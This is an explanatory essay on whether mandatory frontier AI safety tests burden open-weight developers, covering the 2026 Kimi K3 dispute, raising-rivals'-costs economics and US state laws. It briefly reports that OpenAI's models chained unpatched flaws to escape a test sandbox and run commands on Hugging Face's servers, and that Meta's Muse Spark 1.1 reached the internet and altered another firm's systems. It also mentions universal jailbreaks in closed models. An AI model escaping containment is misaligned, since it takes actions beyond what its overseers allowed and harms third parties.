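# Do frontier AI safety testing requirements disadvantage open-weight developers, and is that their purpose?

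## What the dispute is about

Governments have begun to require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to test them for dangerous capabilities and report the results. Some of these models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs. Others are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) and anyone can download, run and modify them. Critics argue that these requirements mainly burden small firms and open-weight developers, and that the leading closed-model companies favour the requirements for that reason. The argument is some years old, but in July 2026 it became a public dispute within the American technology industry.

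### The quarrel of July 2026

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, introduced a model named Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company ranked K3 behind the strongest closed models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the others it had tested. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers who compared models blind on the evaluation platform Arena preferred K3's front-end code to that of every leading US model.

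US officials reacted within a week. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by "distilling" Fable (training on its outputs) at industrial scale. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied the charge. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder's summary in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds.

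On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and others published a letter defending open weights, with 25 signatories by Fortune's count (2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted by Microsoft, argued that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves, keep prices down and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August the list had passed 270 names, but Anthropic had not signed.

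Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that banning American businesses from using them would protect US AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal. He also thought such a ban would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. After the outcry, the administration dropped its plans for the time being.

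The letter and the reply disagree less than the quarrel around them suggests. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but did not mention mandatory testing. The two sides differ on risk. The signatories hold that broad access helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, above all in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence takes years to organise. Much of the July argument concerned a ban on models from one country, which is a different measure from a test that every capable model must pass. Objections to the ban apply to testing rules only to the extent that failing a test can lead to a ban.

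### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model runs on servers that the developer or its licensed host controls, so the developer can monitor use, refuse requests, suspend accounts, and replace a faulty version. A developer that publishes weights loses these powers over every copy that others hold. It cannot withdraw those copies or see how people use them, and a later fix reaches only those who install it. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Both camps accept most of this. Amodei bases his case for caution on it, and the signatories of the July letter wrote that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control".

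Closed models are vulnerable too, even though their developers control them. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, in closed models from xAI and Google. The difference, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, is that a closed lab can patch the model afterwards. Supporters of open weights want developers to give up that control so that no single company decides who may use a model or for what. An incident from the same July supports their case. When OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first asked a closed US model to help analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2,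 an open-weight Chinese model.

Few people can run the largest open models at home. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, to run K3. Most users will probably access such a model through a cloud company, which can log and refuse requests much as a closed developer does but cannot control copies elsewhere.

### What a pre-deployment test consists of

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. Most current proposals cover the three risks listed in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026): help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. In the simplest tests, testers give the model questions and tasks and judge its responses. To test hacking, they put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and give it targets to break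 into. The Hugging Face intrusion began as such a test. OpenAI's models chained together several software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, left the sandbox, and ran commands on an outside company's servers.

Input-output testing examines a model as its developer built it. This covers less of the risk from an open-weight model, since users may run an altered version. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers such testing useful but insufficient for open-weight systems, because auditors need to work on the full model to assess what modification would do. In a thorough test of an open-weight model, testers therefore also try to alter the model themselves.

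Proposals also differ in what happens when a model fails. A rule may require only that the developer publish its results. By contrast, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the US government have standing authority to block frontier releases that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, as Axios noted in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Both are called "testing requirements", and a company can reasonably accept one and oppose the other.

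### Who publishes open-weight models

Open-weight developers differ in size and in what they gain from openness. Some are large firms that profit from something other than the model. Nvidia sells AI chips, and wider use of open models increases demand for them. Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) reports in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. Meta publishes some models and keeps its most advanced ones closed. According to Lü, its interest is in making the basic model free, which limits what closed rivals can charge. Google and OpenAI publish open models alongside the closed ones they sell.

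Other open-weight developers are startups that live on investors' money while they look for revenue, including Mistral in France and Reflection AI and Thinking Machines in the United States. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their developers include a division of the technology giant Alibaba as well as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. By July, Moonshot was in talks on new funding at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Weber and Renbarger (2026) in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*. Non-profit groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI publish models mainly for research. University researchers also depend on open models, because they can examine the models' inner workings in ways that no closed service permits.

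"Open-weight developer" and "small developer" are separate categories. Nvidia, which releases open-weight models, could pay for any test that regulators are likely to devise. A non-profit might be unable to, as might a small company with a closed model.

### Four positions

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises the White House, argues that testing rules entrench incumbents. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it covers instead of the public. During the K3 affair Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs want the government "to eliminate their open-source competition" (Axios, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*,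 2026). In August he compared a testing agency to the DMV, the American motor vehicle office, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval.

Startup groups and their investors describe two ways that safety rules could disadvantage open-weight developers. The first is expense. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and complex compliance frameworks, and that a ten-person startup could not. The second is incompatibility. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) warn of "bans in disguise", duties that an open developer cannot fulfil however much it spends. Their clearest example is a rule that requires developers to revoke a licence, since open-source licences are irrevocable. They also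 cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to guard against misuse and to make a model's actions traceable to it, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. Expense burdens small firms whether they are open or closed, while incompatible duties burden every open developer, including Nvidia. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, is often counted among the groups making these arguments, but ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) makes clear that its director meant a ban when he spoke of an "existential threat" in July.

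Amodei replies that the effect of a rule depends entirely on how legislators write it. In a post on X in August, he argued that Anthropic tries to frame its proposals so that they slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has a threshold of $500 million in revenue, and the federal testing it has advocated is stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. Challengers, including open-weight ones, should gain from this. He thinks AI's need for computing resources concentrates power with or without regulation. His argument is a fair answer to the complaint about expense. It is a weaker answer for an open-weight developer that has caught up with the leaders, as Moonshot nearly had, and Amodei himself supports testing open models as they approach the frontier.

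Others hold that open release is riskier and should face more requirements. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once compared publishing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. More moderately, the report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on assessed risk, arguing that openness can undermine safety where nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes the same idea and adds that more advanced systems would face stricter conditions before release, and that some weights might in future not be made available to the general public at all.

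Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants open-weight and closed models to face the same tests. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing weights is a business decision and should not change what a developer owes the public. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less. He answers the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards by saying that they can do the same to closed models through distillation and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). This answer is only partly convincing, because a closed developer can watch for both and cut off the customer. His argument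 about enforcement is stronger. A US ban on a model that failed its tests would apply to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, even if it could not reach copies abroad.

Amodei also took this position in his July statement, so he holds two of the four. The two are compatible, but the same test can burden developers unequally. If the test includes attempts to remove the safeguards, or if a developer is expected under the law to withdraw a model when someone later finds a fault in it, open models will fail more often than closed ones, even though the wording is the same for both.

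### Three questions in one quarrel

The participants mostly argue about three questions at once: whether a testing rule costs small or open-weight developers more, relative to their means, than it costs large closed ones; whether a difference in risk justifies any difference in cost; and whether anyone sought the rule in order to impose that cost on competitors. Compliance budgets and legal texts help answer the first question. The second depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, and experiments are more useful than budgets for assessing it. Evidence of intent has to come from what companies asked for and what they said when asking.

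Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If a law requires the same audit of every covered developer at the same price, a small firm pays a larger share of its budget than OpenAI does, even if its model is no more dangerous and no competitor lobbied for the law. Restaurants are a familiar example of unequal costs that nobody intended. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, grants that large chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules. His argument supports the rules as a whole, but it does not show that family restaurants ought to pay proportionally more. A defender of unequal AI rules would have to show that developers of open models should bear a larger burden.

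The difference in risk could also be real without any rule reflecting it. The voluntary federal review in the United States apparently leaves out open-weight models, so they bear less of the burden there even if they are more dangerous. Finally, intent can exist without effect. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese models purely for commercial reasons, which Amodei denies on Anthropic's behalf, the restrictions did not follow that summer, so nobody was burdened by them.

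Intent is also the easiest of the three to assume from too little evidence. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argued in July that the heads of the US labs would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. But Amodei has given another reason, the risk of misuse, and supporters of open models could equally be accused of self-interest, since Nvidia sells more chips if those models flourish and startups save money on every request they send to one. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the whole affair a "cage fight" over money and market power with security tacked on. Even if he is right about everyone's motives, they don't affect whether K3 is dangerous.

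## Theory: how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

A rule that costs a company money can still increase its profit if the rule costs competitors more or drives some of them out, because the company can then charge more or sell more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A law requiring every frontier developer to pay for independent tests would cost Anthropic and OpenAI money too, but a company's request for such a law isn't strong evidence of good faith, because the company might still profit from it. Raising rivals' costs works only under certain conditions, and a testing rule for AI meets some of them better than others.

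### Coal wages and the competitive fringe

The idea comes from American coal mining. In the 1950s the miners' union and the large coal companies agreed on high wages for the whole industry. A small operator later alleged in court that they had done so to drive small mines out of business, and the case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, reached the Supreme Court in 1965. Three years later the economist Oliver Williamson explained why a large company might want to pay higher wages. Small mines were less mechanized than large ones, so a wage increase added more to their cost per ton. *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry* later restated the argument as a game between an established firm and a potential entrant, and showed that high wages can keep the entrant out even when both firms use the same technology.

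*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) turned the coal case into a general model. A dominant firm sets the market price. A competitive fringe of smaller firms takes this price as given, and each produces until one more unit would cost more than it brings in. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If the fringe's costs rise, the fringe supplies less at every price, and the dominant firm can charge more for the quantity it already sells. It gains if the increase in price exceeds the increase in its own average cost. The gain is larger when customers keep buying at higher prices.

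The older theory of exclusion was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs is easier because the dominant firm does not have to lose money first and can profit even if no rival leaves. It may also be able to make the cost increase irreversible, which makes the threat more credible. Salop and Scheffman list regulation among the possible methods and note that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

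Higher costs for rivals do not always harm competition. Using a more general version of the model, Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that a profitable cost-raising strategy could even lower the market price. This can happen if the fringe becomes more responsive to price, so that the dominant firm would lose too many customers by charging more. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts ask whether a firm's conduct significantly raised its rivals' costs, and whether this allowed the firm to raise its own price above the competitive level. They expected few claims to pass both steps. They were writing about contracts with suppliers, but their question about price also matters for AI, because a testing rule that bankrupts a startup benefits OpenAI only if OpenAI's customers then have no cheaper alternative.

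### A worked example

Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of an AI service at price p. Ten small firms each supply 0.1(p − 20) units, so their costs start at 20 and rise as they produce more. A leader can supply any quantity at 20 per unit. The leader's most profitable price is 40. Customers then buy 60 units, of which the small firms supply 2 each and the leader supplies the other 40 at a margin of 20, for a profit of 800.

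Now add a rule that costs money on every unit sold, such as a mandatory check on each customer. Let c_f be the level at which the small firms' costs start and c_d the leader's unit cost, both 20 before the rule. The small firms together supply p − c_f, which leaves 100 + c_f − 2p for the leader. Its best price is (100 + c_f + 2c_d)/4, and its profit at that price is

(100 + c_f − 2c_d)² / 8.

The leader gains only if the small firms' cost, c_f, rises by more than twice as much as its own, c_d. When the small firms' costs rise by 10, the leader can charge only 5 more and still sell its 40 units, because customers buy less as the price goes up. The leader therefore profits from a rule that adds 10 to the small firms' costs and 4 to its own, but not from one that adds 10 to everyone's. If customers cared less about price, the necessary ratio would be closer to one.

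Most safety tests, by contrast, are mainly a fixed compliance cost, one that does not grow with output, because a developer tests a model version once, whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. At a price of 40, each small firm earns 20 before paying for any test. If the test costs 15, all ten stay in business, the price does not change, and the leader loses 15. If the test costs 30, the ten cannot all cover it. Four leave, and the leader raises its price to 45. The remaining six now earn 31.25 each, just enough to pay for the test. If a seventh stayed, each would earn less than 28, which would not cover it. The leader earns 1,000 and pays 30, so it nets 970.

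| Rule | Price | Small firms left | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 800 |
| Per unit: 10 for small firms, 4 for the leader | 44.5 | 10 | 840.5 |
| Per unit: 10 for everyone | 47.5 | 10 | 612.5 |
| Fixed test of 15 for everyone | 40 | 10 | 785 |
| Fixed test of 30 for everyone | 45 | 6 | 970 |
| Fixed test of 70 for everyone | 60 | 0 | 1,530 |
| Fixed test of 30 for the leader only | 40 | 10 | 770 |

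The fixed-cost figures assume that the small firms decide whether to stay before the leader sets its price. A leader that could commit to a price before they decide would earn more. If the test cost 15, the leader could charge just under 37.32, too low for any small firm to cover the cost of the test, and make a profit of about 1,070 as the only seller.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) proved a more general version in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. The firms in their basic model are identical, except that one can raise every firm's fixed costs by the same amount, for instance by lobbying for a costly rule. That firm profits from a cost increase just large enough to drive out one rival if each exit raises profit per firm by more than the previous exit did. For example, going from three firms to two must raise profit per firm by more than going from four to three. Most standard models of competition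 between a few firms have this property. The firm can profit even if its own costs rise more than its rivals', and even if it is somewhat less efficient than the rival it drives out. Hviid and Olczak therefore advise officials who assess new rules to be alert when a firm appears to argue against its own narrow interest.

They also state what the strategy requires. A firm must be able to avoid the cost by leaving the market, and its rivals must believe that the firm that raised the cost will stay. The cost must be high enough to make at least one firm leave. In the example, a test that costs less than 20 drives nobody out, so the leader only loses money. Whether actual tests cost enough to make developers leave the market is an empirical question that depends on prices and budgets.

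A rule that raises the leader's profit can still benefit society. When each test costs 30, the combined gains of customers and firms fall from 2,800 to 2,490, and 210 of the 310 lost is the cost of seven tests. If the tests prevent harm worth more than 310, society is better off with them.

### Evidence from workplace and pollution rules

In *Predation through Regulation* (1985), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked for this pattern in American manufacturing. They separated a rule's direct effect on a firm, the cost of complying, from its indirect effect, the advantage the firm gains when the same rule costs its competitors more. Indirect effects can come from a "compliance asymmetry", where officials enforce a rule evenly but some firms, usually the small ones, pay more per unit of output to comply, or from an "enforcement asymmetry", where officials enforce it more strictly against some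 firms than others. Bartel and Thomas had earlier found that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small and non-union firms.

They compared profits and wages across manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 with the costs that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency imposed on each industry. They then examined whether regulation did less damage in industries with larger plants, more union members, or more employment in the northern and midwestern states. They concluded that large, unionised firms in those states were gaining wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms in the south and west.

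The study is good evidence that uneven costs can outweigh direct ones, but the measurements are rough. Bartel and Thomas had figures for industries, not for individual firms, and for workplace safety they used fines in 22 states as a stand-in for the cost of compliance. They conceded that their case that the rules were predatory was incomplete, because they had not weighed the benefits to workers and the environment. They also did not examine whether anyone had lobbied for the rules to burden competitors.

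Scheffman, who had helped to create the theory, later reviewed it with Higgins in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*. They found no convincing evidence that the strategy had been a significant problem historically, except where firms used government to exclude competitors. They also warned of false positives, because ordinary competition hurts rivals and leads them to complain. Scheffman recalled working at the Federal Trade Commission on a case against the eight largest American oil companies, which the agency suspected of squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and contained hints about how to shut them out, but they did not establish that the squeeze had taken place. Sales figures showed that the independents were growing, partly because the large companies were selling them more petrol. One could similarly check whether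 open-weight AI developers are growing, although growth would not by itself refute the theory, since they might have grown faster without the rules.

### Capture, coalitions and the right to lobby

The exception Scheffman and Higgins allow is the one that matters for AI testing, and it has its own literature. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Before Stigler, many people assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures in the public interest. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with that idea.

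Stigler's claim is too broad to settle a particular case. A ProMarket retrospective, published fifty years after Stigler's article, put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the more moderate view of Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, who accepted that health and safety rules can do good on balance and still favour large, established firms, which can bear the administrative costs more easily. This version is the most useful for AI because it allows that the same rule can protect both the public and incumbents.

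The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how the two kinds of support can combine. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the same bans because their legal competitors had to close that day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had a financial interest in seeing it last. In AI, a biosecurity researcher and a company that wants fewer competitors could support the same testing bill, and a single company could have both motives.

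American law mostly permits such coalitions. In 1961 the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* that railroads had not violated antitrust law by campaigning for legislation that would hurt truckers. *Pennington*, the case that inspired the theory of raising rivals' costs, extended this protection to the lobbying of executive officials. The small coal operator had complained that the union and the large companies asked the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power agency. The Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials were lawful even if their purpose was to eliminate competition. The protection does not cover shams, such as a series of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival with the proceedings.

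An AI company that asks Congress for a testing law, whether sincerely or cynically, would therefore probably not have to explain its motives to an antitrust court. Anyone who wants to know those motives has to infer them from the company's public positions and from what it asks for in private.

### Four ways a testing rule can disadvantage an open-weight developer

Critics of testing rules often speak of a single "burden". It consists of at least four separate ones, and they fall on different developers.

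The simplest mechanism depends on developer size. If a test costs every developer the same amount, the smallest developer has the highest compliance cost share, which is the cost divided by a developer's revenue or budget. This is the fixed-cost case of the worked example, and it applies to both open and closed models.

Testing costs are also harder to recover for a developer that gives its weights away. A closed developer earns a margin on all later use of its model, while an open-weight developer earns only part of that margin, because others can run the model without paying it. Suppose that a model will generate a margin of 100 over its life, of which an open-weight developer would capture 20. A test costing 30 would make an open release unprofitable, but a closed release of the same model would still earn 70. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts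 of AI Openness Regulation*, similarly assume that the more open a model is, the less its developer can charge for its use, and that indirect benefits such as reputation have to make up the difference. Open-weight developers can still earn some revenue. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). But if the licence allows it, a competing cloud company can host the same weights without having paid for the test, and can undercut Alibaba's price.

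Delay is harder to assess. New models overtake old ones within months, so a review of fixed length uses up part of a model's commercial life. A startup also has to pay salaries while it waits. A closed developer may be able to use its model internally during the review, or offer it to a few selected customers if the rule allows, whereas weights shared with a few people can easily spread to everyone. But a wait could hurt the leader most, since the company with the best model loses part of its lead every week its model waits and followers catch up. If every model waits equally long, challengers could benefit. Who benefits depends on details such as whether reviewers work faster on models that resemble ones they have already seen.

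The remaining burden comes from conditions that an open-weight developer cannot meet however much it spends. A rule may require developers to withdraw a faulty model or monitor how people use it, and they cannot do either for copies that others hold. In the terms of the worked example, such a rule raises the cost of open release without limit. Ramaswamy and Perault call rules like this "bans in disguise". Commercial advantage and safety are hardest to separate here, because the developer's inability to recall a model both makes the rule exclusionary and makes a dangerous release harder to correct.

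Large sponsors escape some of these burdens. A company that sells chips or cloud services earns money when people run open models, whoever developed them. It will pay for a test if the release brings in enough extra sales of chips or computing time, even if the model itself earns nothing. Nvidia is probably large enough to absorb the cost of a test and the loss of licence revenue, but it still faces delays and conditions that are impossible to meet. A costly test without such conditions might therefore leave the number of leading open models much the same while reducing the number of independent startups and non-profits that release them. That would harm competition, though a count of open releases would not reveal it.

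The AI market also differs from the textbook one in ways that make the strategy less attractive. It has several leaders instead of one, so a company that lobbies for a costly rule pays for the lobbying alone and shares the benefit with its closest competitors. Many fringe firms are Chinese, and an American law reaches them only through the companies that host or distribute their models. If untested foreign models replaced the four small firms that leave in the example, the price would stay at 40 and the leader would earn 770, less than it earned without the rule. Open weights that are already public would also keep limiting what the leaders can charge, at least until those models became obsolete. To profit from testing rules, a closed lab would need them to cover imports and cloud hosts as well as domestic developers.

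### A model of rules that reward openness

Two groups have modelled openness in AI mathematically. Their work helps to show when a developer will publish its weights, though neither group set out to study the burden of safety tests.

Qiu and colleagues describe a game between a "generalist", who has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it to a particular field. A regulator first announces a threshold θ between 0 and 1. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale ω from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to invest in raising its performance from α₀ to α₁. If ω is below θ, the model counts as closed and the generalist pays a penalty P. The generalist's payoff is

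(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − P,

where the last term disappears if the model is open enough. The generalist's bargained share of revenue, δ, counts for less as openness rises, while the reputational benefit, ε, counts for more. Releasing a model openly costs α₀ω, so it costs more for a better model. Hosting, at a rate c, costs less when users run the model themselves.

Without regulation, generalists in this game tend to open weak models partly and keep strong ones closed. A weak model needs the specialist's improvements in order to sell, and a strong one earns enough without them. With regulation, the generalist complies only if the penalty is large enough:

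P > θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

If the penalty is smaller than that, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. Both firms can be worse off as a result, and no model becomes more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the generalist does not release the model at all. For weak models, there is a middle range in which the rule benefits both firms because it leads them to an open arrangement they would not have reached by bargaining. For strong models, a rule that works transfers value from the generalist to the specialist.

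The penalty in this game falls on closed models, whereas critics of testing complain of a burden on open ones. It represents an exemption for open-source developers, like the one in the EU's AI Act. The game also has only one generalist, so the generalist has no rival whose costs it could raise. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the safety risks of stronger models. Their formula can still be adapted to a testing rule, because they count safety risk management for open models as part of the cost of open release. If a rule doubled that cost, the term α₀/α₁ in their condition would double too, and keeping the generalist open would require a larger penalty on closed models. An exemption from paperwork could then fail to offset a demanding test, especially for the strongest models.

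### A model of openness and competition

Xu and colleagues include a rival, which Qiu and colleagues' game lacks. In their model (revised November 2026), an established developer sells access to an AI model in the first of two periods, and an entrant offers an alternative in the second. Their customer is a "deployer", a company that builds an application on the AI model. The established developer chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to be. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, which increases use. But it also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt later, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations. Experience favors the established developer, because the more the deployer uses the first model, the better it learns to work with it.

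The deployer's cost of building an application of quality Q in the second period is

cQ² / ((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)) with the entrant's model, and cQ² / ((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)) with the established one.

Here η₁ is the established developer's openness in the first period, Q₁ is the quality of the first application (and so how much people used it), k is the strength of learning, and η₂ is the openness of whichever model the deployer chooses in the second period. In equilibrium both developers are then fully open and charge the same low fee, so the deployer stays with the established developer if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, meaning that experience helps the established developer at least as much as openness helps the entrant.

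Xu and colleagues find three strategies. When learning is weak, the developer chooses "Harvest", opening the model fully, charging a high fee, and letting the customer leave later. With stronger learning, it may choose "Defend", keeping the high fee but restricting openness so that the customer stays. When learning is stronger still, it may choose "Dominate", with a low fee and more openness than under Defend, because heavy early use ties the customer to the model anyway. A law requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer hold the customer and so raises its fee while it still can. In some cases, the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of openness. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap", which can disappear if deployers can transfer their experience from one model to another.

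The results depend on strong simplifications. The competing models are about equally capable, the developer can choose between only two fees, and the baseline assumes that the entrant will appear. The model leaves out compliance costs and safety benefits, so it cannot show whether a testing rule would help or harm open-weight developers. It does show that a developer may restrict openness for purely commercial reasons, without a testing rule. If companies publish fewer weights after a law takes effect, the law is only one possible explanation. A Harvest developer earns revenue from its customer only in the first period, so it would have less income to pay for a test than a developer that keeps its customer.

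### Telling strategy from safety

A company that wants to burden its rivals and a company that fears dangerous models may both ask for mandatory tests. They should differ over the details, because a test that no rival has to take is useless for burdening rivals but may still prevent harm.

| Choice | If the aim is to burden rivals | If the aim is safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | Low enough to include smaller competitors | Set by capability, so that weaker models fall outside |
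| Exemptions for small or open-weight developers | Opposes them, even where the added risk is small | Accepts them where the added risk is small, opposes them where it is large |
| Rules that bind the leader most | Resists them, or accepts them only alongside duties for rivals | Accepts them if the leader's models are the most dangerous |
| Help with the cost of tests | Opposes public funding or free tests for small developers | Welcomes it, because more models get tested |

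The coverage threshold, the level of compute, revenue or capability above which a rule applies, is the easiest of these to observe. In the worked example, a test required only of the leader reduces its profit from 800 to 770 with no offsetting gain, so it is hard to accuse a company that proposes such a rule of using it to raise rivals' costs. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 would likewise count in Anthropic's favour, because it spares most startups. A threshold is weaker evidence of motive when it covers rivals near the frontier, because someone who feared Kimi K3's capabilities and someone who feared its prices would both want the rule to cover its developer, Moonshot.

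A company's position on exempting open models is better evidence of its motives when the models are weak. No strong safety argument supports expensive tests for a small model that adds little to what people can already do with existing tools, so a company that insists on them probably has another reason. Opposing an exemption for the most capable open models is much weaker evidence of another motive, because the company may believe that open release makes those models more dangerous. Whether that belief is right depends on evidence about marginal risk.

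A company's willingness to accept a costly rule is weak evidence that it isn't trying to hurt its rivals. Hviid and Olczak showed that a firm can gain from a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals, provided the rivals leave the market. A closed lab with billions in revenue could offer to pay ten times what a startup pays and still profit. Stronger evidence would be the lab accepting duties that its smaller competitors escape, such as tests of models it uses only internally, or a mandatory wait before it releases a model far ahead of everyone else's.

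Help with testing costs best distinguishes the two aims, because it keeps the safety test and removes most of the commercial advantage. If the government paid for every small developer's test in the example, no developer would leave the market, the price would stay at 40, and the leader would be 30 worse off. A company that wanted the test for its own sake would have little reason to object to the subsidy. Its lobbyists might still oppose it for other reasons, such as new taxes on large developers to fund it, so it is also necessary to check who would pay.

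Opponents of testing deserve the same scrutiny. A chip maker whose sales depend on open models has a commercial reason to resist even a cheap test that would reliably catch dangerous ones. If its real objection is the burden on startups, it should drop that objection once startups are exempt or someone else pays for their tests.

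## Which developers the state and European laws cover

Three American states and the European Union have enacted safety rules for the most capable models. Under all three state laws, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, and its strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

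| Law and duty | Coverage threshold | Start | Maximum penalty | Do open weights change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: publish a basic report, report incidents within 15 days | 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | No civil penalty | No |
| California SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | 10²⁶ and $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
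| New York RAISE Act: publish a basic report, report incidents within 72 hours | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | No civil penalty | No |
| New York RAISE Act: register, publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments | 10²⁶ and $500 million | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | No |
| Illinois SB 315: publish a basic report, report incidents within 72 hours | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | No civil penalty | No |
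| Illinois SB 315: register | 10²⁶ and $500 million | January 2027 | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | No |
| Illinois SB 315: publish and follow a framework, hire an independent auditor every year | 10²⁶ and $500 million | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
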